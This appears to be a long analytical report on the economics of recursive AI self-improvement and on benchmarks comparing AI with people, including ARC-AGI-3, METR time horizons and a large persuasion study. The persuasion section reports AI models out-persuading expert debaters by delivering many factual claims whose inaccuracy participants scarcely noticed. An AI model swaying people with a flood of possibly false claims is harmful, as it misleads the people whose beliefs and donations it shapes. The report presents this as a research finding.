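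Even if each doubling takes longer than the last, progress could be very fast at first. Automating the research would add a huge workforce all at once, and Eth and Davidson guessed that this might cut the doubling time of AI efficiency from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency would still improve roughly thirtyfold in under a year, before progress became much slower. Machines could therefore pull well ahead of people in AI research without an intelligence explosion.

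### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion lack adequate support. His reasons for doubt include diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical limits, and he thinks neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes these doubts.

Bostrom used "recalcitrance" to mean the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, and suggested that it might fall quickly as the system improved. He pointed to computer hardware and software, whose record suggested that capability doubled every 18 months. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad replies that hardware improvements over the past fifty years have brought diminishing gains in intelligence, which suggests that recalcitrance has been rising. This seems right as a criticism of Bostrom's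 inference, because doubling a computer's speed does not necessarily double its intelligence.

Evidence from outside AI also supports Thorstad. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes economists who find that research productivity is falling sharply. In fields such as computer chips, agriculture and drug development, it has taken more and more researchers to keep progress at the same rate. The article also includes a reply from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who argue that growth can still accelerate if the returns to producing ideas diminish slowly enough.

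Both sides are making claims about r. Thorstad's criticism works well against arguments that assume steady or rising returns, as Chalmers's does. It doesn't refute the growth model, which already includes diminishing returns and leaves how steep they are to be measured. Thorstad can still fairly say that the burden of proof is on those who expect something so unusual, and a few estimates of r that fall on both sides of the critical value of 1 don't meet that burden.

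### Tasks that resist automation

The growth model assumes that AI does all of the research. If people still do even a little of it, their part can limit the speed of the whole. Suppose AI does 90% of the work on a project instantly, while the remaining 10% takes as long as before and has to happen in sequence. The project then goes ten times as fast, and improving the AI can't speed it up further until somebody automates some of the remaining 10%.

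*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could produce a growth spurt. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each take half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's share to almost nothing halves the total computing power needed, and the other process then accounts for nearly all of what remains. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a piece of code uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

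There is some reason to think current systems find the easier improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from what several researchers have observed: AI agents contribute to frontier research on their own but pick only its low-hanging fruit. The paper compares an agent to a robot helping with an apple harvest. The robot might clear the lower branches very fast without making the upper ones any easier to reach. A company that watched only the first hour could badly overestimate how much the robot will pick in a day.

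How much these bottlenecks matter depends on whether the hard tasks stay hard. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite a theoretical result by Davidson and three economists showing that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could cause explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. They also acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks are likely to stay hard.

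### Thinkers without enough computers

AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs of its products. Automating the researchers would give a company far more ideas to test but, at least at first, no more computers to test them on.

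The outcome depends on how easily extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If L is research labour and K is computing power, and both matter equally at the start, a standard formula for research output is

R = (½L<sup>ρ</sup> + ½K<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Set both inputs to 1, then let labour grow a million times while computing power stays fixed.

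| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Research output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 2 times as much |
| 1 (the limit as ρ approaches 0) | 1,000 times as much |
| 2 | about 250,000 times as much |

In the first row, multiplying the number of researchers by a million only doubles their output, because nearly all of them are waiting for computing time. Whenever σ is below 1, there is a ceiling on how much extra researchers can add, so a software-only explosion stalls whatever the value of r. There is no ceiling when σ is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, the result depends on r and on how much extra labour raises output. In this example, doubling labour multiplies output by only √2, so progress accelerates only if r, measured against labour and computing power together, is above 2.

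Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive. The answer depends heavily on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, a software-driven explosion is impossible on the limited data available, according to Chan and colleagues.

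More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson pointed out that if a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. But this helps less if the scale of the best models grows just as fast, because researchers may learn little about next year's best model from an experiment at the scale of last year's. There is some evidence that small tests can be enough. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But predicting how a known method will behave at a larger scale is probably easier than discovering in a small experiment that a new method will work in a large model.

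### Chips, electricity and time

A software-driven explosion would not need new chips to start. But the supply of chips and electricity is still relevant, because the software progress used to estimate r happened while that supply was growing very fast. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the world's total AI computing capacity now doubles about every seven months.

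Some of the best software ideas bring large gains only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a lot when there is plenty of computing power for training and relatively little when there isn't. If most future ideas are like this, a company with fixed hardware could discover excellent algorithms but be unable to use them. Cunningham and colleagues also consider the possibility that researchers found methods suited to large scale because they knew more computers were coming, and might otherwise have found different ones.

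Adding hardware is slow, because factories, data centres and power supplies take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues list electricity, capital and the size of the economy as possible limits on further growth. Local opposition is another. They cite a report in The Economist that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that projects worth $85 billion had been cancelled over three years. Better AI brings in money for more computers, and this economic loop could loosen these limits over time. But the loop depends on construction, so it can't by itself compress years of progress into weeks.

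Time limits growth even with unlimited hardware. Ord calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the "generation time". He shows that growth can reach a vertical asymptote (the infinity in the worked example) only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each new generation takes three months to train, there are only four generations a year. Each may be a bigger improvement than the last, but capability can't reach infinity in a finite number of generations.

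Training runs for the largest models can take three months or more, which matters for the example with r = 1.2, in which doublings eventually take a week. Eth and Davidson suggested using part of the efficiency gains to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could cut the run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. Companies can also keep improving an existing model without training a new one. Chan and colleagues consider both options and say it is unclear how far either can go. Some minimum delay seems unavoidable, since experiments take time and chip speed is limited.

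Ord also found a family of equations that grow faster than any exponential but never become infinite. They fall between exponential growth and growth with an asymptote, whereas the usual growth equation goes straight from one to the other as its exponent passes 1. So even if sceptics show that the singularity is impossible, progress may not be gradual.

### Why the loop was not yet strong enough

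In a paper of 15 September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI could already keep speeding up its own progress with no further growth in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. They multiplied three quantities, and a product above 1 would mean that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

The first is the return to research, which plays much the same role as r. They set it to 1 because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research had both been roughly tripling each year. The third is how much capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, rises as algorithms become more efficient. The index combines many benchmarks into one score. Their estimate of 6.5 means a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

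There is almost no data on the second quantity, how much each extra point adds to research effort, so they calculated how large it would have to be to keep the loop from slowing down. The answer is 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. At that rate, the 4.5 points gained from doubling efficiency are enough to double research effort too.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure was 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, which is well below 15%. They think the staff's figure is very likely too high. Engineers' work is also only part of research, so the true gain in research effort was probably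 even smaller.

The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The paper lists estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold. Using tenfold and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But if AI only doubled productivity, the top of the range in a survey of technical workers, the gain per point would be about 4%. The calculation also pairs a gain reported for one model with another model's score.

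A two-year average can also hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a July 2026 note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. There was probably no good evidence of a self-sustaining loop by mid-2026, but no large margin of safety either.

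### The 22-author paper

On 28 September 2026, two weeks after the economists' paper, Chan and colleagues argued that governments should prepare now for an intelligence explosion. They define this as years of progress in months or less, which does not require anything to become infinite. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped pioneer the methods behind modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

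They first estimated the size of the AI workforce. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours of work. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of work per day. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with thousands of human researchers at the frontier companies. The estimate assumes that future expert-level systems will need about as much computing power to run as today's. If those systems need a hundred times as many tokens to do expert work, the workforce would be a hundredth of the size.

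To account for diminishing returns, Chan and colleagues used work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r in three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. They averaged these estimates, started from a doubling time of 4.5 months, and calculated that the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

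That calculation uses a more flexible model than A = E<sup>r</sup>. It treats r as λ divided by β, where λ describes how the rate of progress responds to more researchers and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. This is surprisingly high. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, and the paper itself lists duplication as a friction. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, each doubling takes about 82% as long as the last instead of 76%, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. Progress still accelerates, but the dates depend heavily on λ, which nobody has measured well.

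The paper reports most of its other weaknesses. The 90% ranges for r are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so the data for two of the three areas are compatible with progress that fades. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting people who had published papers in a field, which can make r too high or too low. Growing computing power may have caused some of the gains credited to software, which would make r too high. Leaving out improvements made after the main training would make it too low. Economists have also tested these models only on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than the growth the paper considers.

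Training data could be another obstacle. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. AI research might escape this limit, because agents can make a change, run the program and see whether it helped. Biology often requires feedback from physical experiments, which is slower and more expensive.

The paper concludes that a coherent pathway to an explosion exists and is consistent with the evidence. It accepts the economists' finding that AI had not yet reached the threshold, but adds that newer systems were probably getting close. This is a fair statement of the evidence but a weak claim, since a pathway to a slowdown is consistent with the same evidence. The paper's case for preparing rests on the stakes as much as on the probability. The paper is also not independent support for the earlier work.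 Eth and Davidson are among its 22 authors, and Whitfill, who helped produce the key estimates of r, is also one of the nine economists. A small group of researchers supplies most of the numbers the debate depends on.

### What would be growing

In these models, A can explode without any machine becoming cleverer. If software improvements only make AI cheaper to run, they produce a vast number of automated researchers no more able than the first ones. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and says that an intelligence explosion itself has yet to be modelled. He regards the efficiency version as something like a lower bound, since the automated researchers could also work on making better minds. An efficiency explosion would resemble Bostrom's collective superintelligence and share its weakness, which is that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be no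 substitute for one genius, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

AI might also become better at improving AI without becoming equally better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to find better algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Progress can accelerate itself as long as gains in the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research. AI could then improve quickly at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, but much more slowly at messier tasks. The economists consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration across the board, although a narrow system might discover a method of learning that works for all kinds of tasks. A narrow intelligence explosion would make AI's capabilities even more uneven than they are today, but it would not by itself end humanity's place as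 the most capable intelligence.

Theory can show which claims follow from which assumptions. An explosion doesn't necessarily follow from fully automated research, nor a slowdown from diminishing returns. But r and the elasticity of substitution have to be measured, and theory can't establish when research will be automated, though every version of the argument starts by assuming that it has been.

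AI companies hold much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models, and how many of their technical advances AI produced. The best way to test whether labour can substitute for computing power would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each, but that would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice both. If they expected doubling the researchers alone to achieve nearly as much as doubling both, computing power would be less of an obstacle than sceptics think.

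## Tests and contests between machines and people

Few tests give machines and people the same task under exactly the same rules. A "human score" depends on who took part, what they had to work with, and how the organisers scored their attempts.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games based on Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficient learning. Players see a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells them the rules or the goal, so they have to experiment, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

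To measure human performance, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, recorded 486 members of the public playing candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game was solved by some of the people who tried it, and a typical person might well fail several.

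The score measures how many actions a player needs. For each level, the human baseline *h* is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it. A machine that finishes the level in *a* actions gets (*h*/*a*)², so one that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third. A machine that matches the baseline on every level scores 100%.

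When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model could get that score by finishing the first level of about four of the 55 test games at the human pace and completing no other levels.

A pseudonymous forum commenter, momom2, called the contrast between 100% and 0.50% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to get the result they wanted. The complaint is partly fair, because people who gave up on a level don't affect its baseline, squaring magnifies inefficiency, and a cap on the score hides most superhuman performance. But the scoring rule can't explain the launch results. The foundation stops a machine once it has used five times the human median, so any level a machine finishes is worth about 4% or more. A model that slowly finished every level would have scored several times what Opus 4.6 did. The early models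 were inefficient, but they also failed to finish most levels.

That changed within six months. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9%, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness.

### What the harness changes

In the Standard harness, which gave the lower score, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Decoder explains that this official set-up discards a model's reasoning after each action. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning and summarises the older parts of a long game, a process called "compaction".

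Keeping the reasoning mattered more than how much Astra did. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness. OpenAI's July post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

People often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW made this mistake in its own launch coverage. Within the Standard harness, the score still rose eightfold, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

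The Standard harness is better for comparing models, because every developer's model gets the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human players also remembered what they had just been thinking. In that harness, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is strong evidence that it learned these games more efficiently than the ordinary people who finished them. It doesn't show that Astra would beat the best human players, because the baseline is a median.

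Even 62.7% is closer to human performance than it looks. A machine could get that score by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people use, since (1/1.26)² is about 0.63. It could get a similar score by using as many actions as people but failing the last level of every five-level game.

The best newer models score at or near the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, released on 17 November, at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The list gives no harness for these scores, but its figure of 99.95% for GPT-6 is close to Astra's result in the Provider Adapter, so the newer scores probably come from similar conditions. People still far outscore many other recent models. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42% in October, and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%.

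ARC Prize had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games have fixed goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize argues that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

In ARC Prize's own results, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, the next test in the series, so a high score on one test of learning did not predict a high score on the next. A sceptic could object that the foundation can always design another test and postpone the verdict, but the gap between these scores is a good reason for caution.

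### Changing people's minds

A persuasion contest measures whether people change their minds, so there is no answer key that a model could have memorised. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person.

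The table gives the effects in percentage points, relative to the control group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The tournament performers were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people. The researchers also estimated each persuader's effect separately, and none exceeded the AI average.

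Forty-three debaters came back to practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This coaching hardly helped. Their effect rose by one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

Limiting the AI's speed and length did close the gap. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

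Across all the human and AI groups, the number of checkable claims predicted the persuasive effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

In Bostrom's terms, this looks like an advantage of speed more than of quality. The machine could have outperformed the champions without better arguments, by fitting many more factual claims into each conversation. Speed is still an advantage outside the laboratory, where a chatbot has no reason to type slowly. But there is less reason to expect the same lead in a spoken debate, where nobody can say 300 words in a second.

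The fourth experiment tested whether persuasion also changed what people did. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. However, the stakes were tiny, and the canvassers had to persuade strangers by typing.

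The effects on attitudes mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human conversations had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The study shows that AI can be more persuasive than experts in a single text conversation, but it provides much less evidence about AI's influence on people's long-term beliefs. Politicians, experienced salespeople or friends whom the participants already trusted might also have done better than the human persuaders in the study.

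### Mathematics problems with known answers

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Live Science reports that OpenAI claimed 98% for GPT-6 Astra fourteen months later.

The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the problems changed in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43 problems instead of 50, and the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath. An error in an answer key can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong, so some early models may have done slightly better than their scores suggest. But errors on that scale can't account for a rise from 5% to 98%, so most of the improvement must be real or come from contamination, where a model's training data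 included the test or something very like it.

These scores compare Astra with an answer key, not with mathematicians working under the same conditions. Someone knew how to solve each problem, but Astra's achievement is partly its breadth, since research mathematicians specialise and it is hard to imagine one person solving nearly the whole set.

### Many tests on one scale

A benchmark stops being informative once the best models approach 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining easy and hard benchmarks. According to the online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it uses item response theory to place the difficulty of benchmarks and the capability of models on one scale, so two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

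Epoch AI fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each benchmark. In its usual form, the expected score is

s = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−k(c−d)</sup>)

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and k is how steeply scores rise. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a k of 0.2. A model at 150 should score 50%, a model at 160 about 88%, and a model at 170 about 98%. The second ten points of capability raise the score much less than the first ten, so this benchmark says little about models far above 160. Harder benchmarks have to take over from there.

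GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. Epoch AI's record score then rose to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December, 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 and 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June. The margins of error for the last two overlap, so it isn't certain that Fable 5 was better. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives that model 167 in September. The record thus rose 17 points in 13 months, or almost 16 a year, only slightly faster than the 14 a year Epoch AI measured since September 2024. Progress on this measure has been fast but steady, without the sudden jump seen on ARC-AGI-3.

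The index can't show whether machines have passed people, because its scale is anchored to models. If GPT-5 is defined as 150, Astra's score of 167 measures how far it has moved from GPT-5, but not how far either model is from a person. Like any single number, the score also hides how much a model's ability varies between tasks.

### Leaks, marking and self-reported scores

Keeping the questions secret is the usual defence against contamination, but it may not be enough. The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles similar to the public examples, solve them, check the solutions by computer and train on the successful reasoning. After training on millions of these, the model would find a secret puzzle of the same type familiar. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two tests, deliberately or not. When the foundation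 tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly matched numbers to the colours that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation kept 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones. Developers could still have trained on similar games of their own, and outsiders can't check everything that went into a closed model. Special preparation can have a large but narrow effect. In one early experiment, researchers at Duke University built a harness with a few of the public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it.

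Tests also have a subtler bias towards tasks with clear answers. Test designers need a quick, reliable way to mark attempts, as developers do in reinforcement learning, so tests tend to use the kinds of task that models have practised most. A machine's average score on such tests probably overstates how well it would do at other tasks, such as settling a dispute between colleagues. This criticism only partly applies to the persuasion study, which measured success by changes in people's opinions and still found that the AI won.

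Developers also choose which of their results to announce. According to Live Science, a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6%, but the published version gave it as 99.9%. Both figures appear in ARC Prize's results, which cover six reasoning settings, and 99.9% was the highest score. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford University, linked the change in OpenAI's figures to "benchmaxxing", the practice of repeating a test under slightly different conditions to find the highest possible score.

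The same caution applies to scores for the newest models. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which Fable used a fallback model. The claim may still be true, but a lead of this size could depend partly on which nine tasks were missing.

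Independent testing helps, but it doesn't settle which tests should count. Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own evaluations, initially gave Astra 61 on its combined index, no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. After the company revised the index on 7 September, Astra tied for first place with Claude Fable 5.1 at 53, according to *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026).

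### One person or an organised group

Both ARC-AGI-3 and the persuasion study compare a machine with people working alone. This matters a lot for persuasion, because the AI's lead came from how much information it could deliver. A campaign team could compete by writing detailed answers in advance and having several people on hand to choose among them. The experiment's rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but they also prevented this approach, because participants couldn't paste text and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply.

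Costs on ARC-AGI-3 allow a rough comparison between a machine and a group of people. Astra's run, which scored 99.9%, cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. A human attempt cost about $13, or $18 if the player earned the bonus for solving the game. An organiser could hire about 19 people at the higher rate for the price of one machine attempt. If each person had only a 20% chance of finishing a game, the minimum success rate the foundation accepted in its trials, the chance that all 19 would fail would be 0.8<sup>19</sup>, or about 1.4%, so the group would solve nearly every game too.

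In September 2026, a small group of ordinary people could still roughly match the best machine at finishing ARC-AGI-3 games for the same money, even though the machine learned more efficiently. The group would use far more actions in total, which counts as a sign of lower intelligence on ARC-AGI-3, but an employer who only needed the puzzle solved might not care.

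## How long a task machines can finish alone

An ARC-AGI-3 game has to fit into a 90-minute session, but writing a large program or designing an experiment can take a skilled person weeks. METR compares AI systems with people on tasks of many lengths. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, so a model with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, or run all night and fail.

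### How METR calculates a horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It first timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks. These range from one second to 16 hours of human work, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR then ran each model about eight times on every task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and recorded how often it succeeded.

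The last step is to fit a logistic curve, the same S-shape that Epoch AI uses for its Capabilities Index. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting one curve per model to predict its chance of success from the human time. The curve uses the logarithm of that time, so going from 10 minutes to 20 counts as the same step as going from 10 hours to 20. One way to write it is

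odds of success = (h / t)<sup>b</sup>

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Odds of 4 mean four successes for every failure, or 80%. When t equals h the odds are 1, which is 50%.

### Why one model has two very different horizons

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original tasks but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two numbers determine the whole curve. The first horizon is 10.7 times the second, and the odds of success fall from 4 to 1 at the shorter length to even at the longer one, so b is ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.58. Each time the task length doubles, the odds of success fall by a third.

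| Human time for the task | Success the curve predicts for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The 50% and 80% horizons are far apart because the curve of success rate against task length is shallow. If it were twice as steep, the 80% horizon would be 88 minutes with the same 50% horizon.

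A shallow curve means that length is a fairly poor guide to which tasks the model will fail. If an agent had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. Opus 4.5 did worse than that on short tasks, so some of them must have been hard for reasons other than length.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that reliability has always been the main problem with generative AI. He wants figures for 95% and 99%. For Opus 4.5, the fitted curve implies about two minutes at 95% and seven seconds at 99%, compared with nearly five hours at 50%.

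I doubt anyone should take the seven seconds literally, though, because at that level flaws in the test matter as much as flaws in the model. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it removed 15 of the original 170 and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring contained errors. Even a perfect worker might have failed some of those tasks. The middle of the curve is easier to estimate, and METR also publishes the 80% figures.

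How useful a 50% success rate is depends on whether someone can recognise a success. If four attempts are independent and each has an even chance, at least one succeeds 94% of the time. That is very useful for a proof that Lean can check, but much less useful for a business plan, because the customer may not find out for a year which of the four was good. Attempts at the same task also aren't fully independent, since a model that misunderstands a problem once will often misunderstand it again.

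### From minutes to a working week

In its January revision, METR expanded the collection to 228 tasks and gave new estimates for 14 models. The table shows the 50% horizons of several leading ones.

| Model | Released | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 min | 4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min |
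| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with an estimate of about 12 hours. Faster Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and includes METR's caution that measurements at that level are noisy. By November, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to METR's latest results, which The Information reported and Faisal (2026) relays in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

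The published doubling times vary more than one might expect, given that they describe the same progress.

| Models included | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Horizons that double every 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months, become 3.6 times as long each year, and horizons that double every 89 days become about 17 times as long. The November figure that Faisal reports, a doubling every 3.6 months, implies tenfold growth a year.

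Part of the variation comes from the period measured. Progress was faster after 2024, when developers were expanding reinforcement learning. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post on the January revision, predicts that progress will slow once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of spending on computing power. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A fourth measure, which gives models no external tools, does not show a similar acceleration, although there is too little earlier data on it to be sure.

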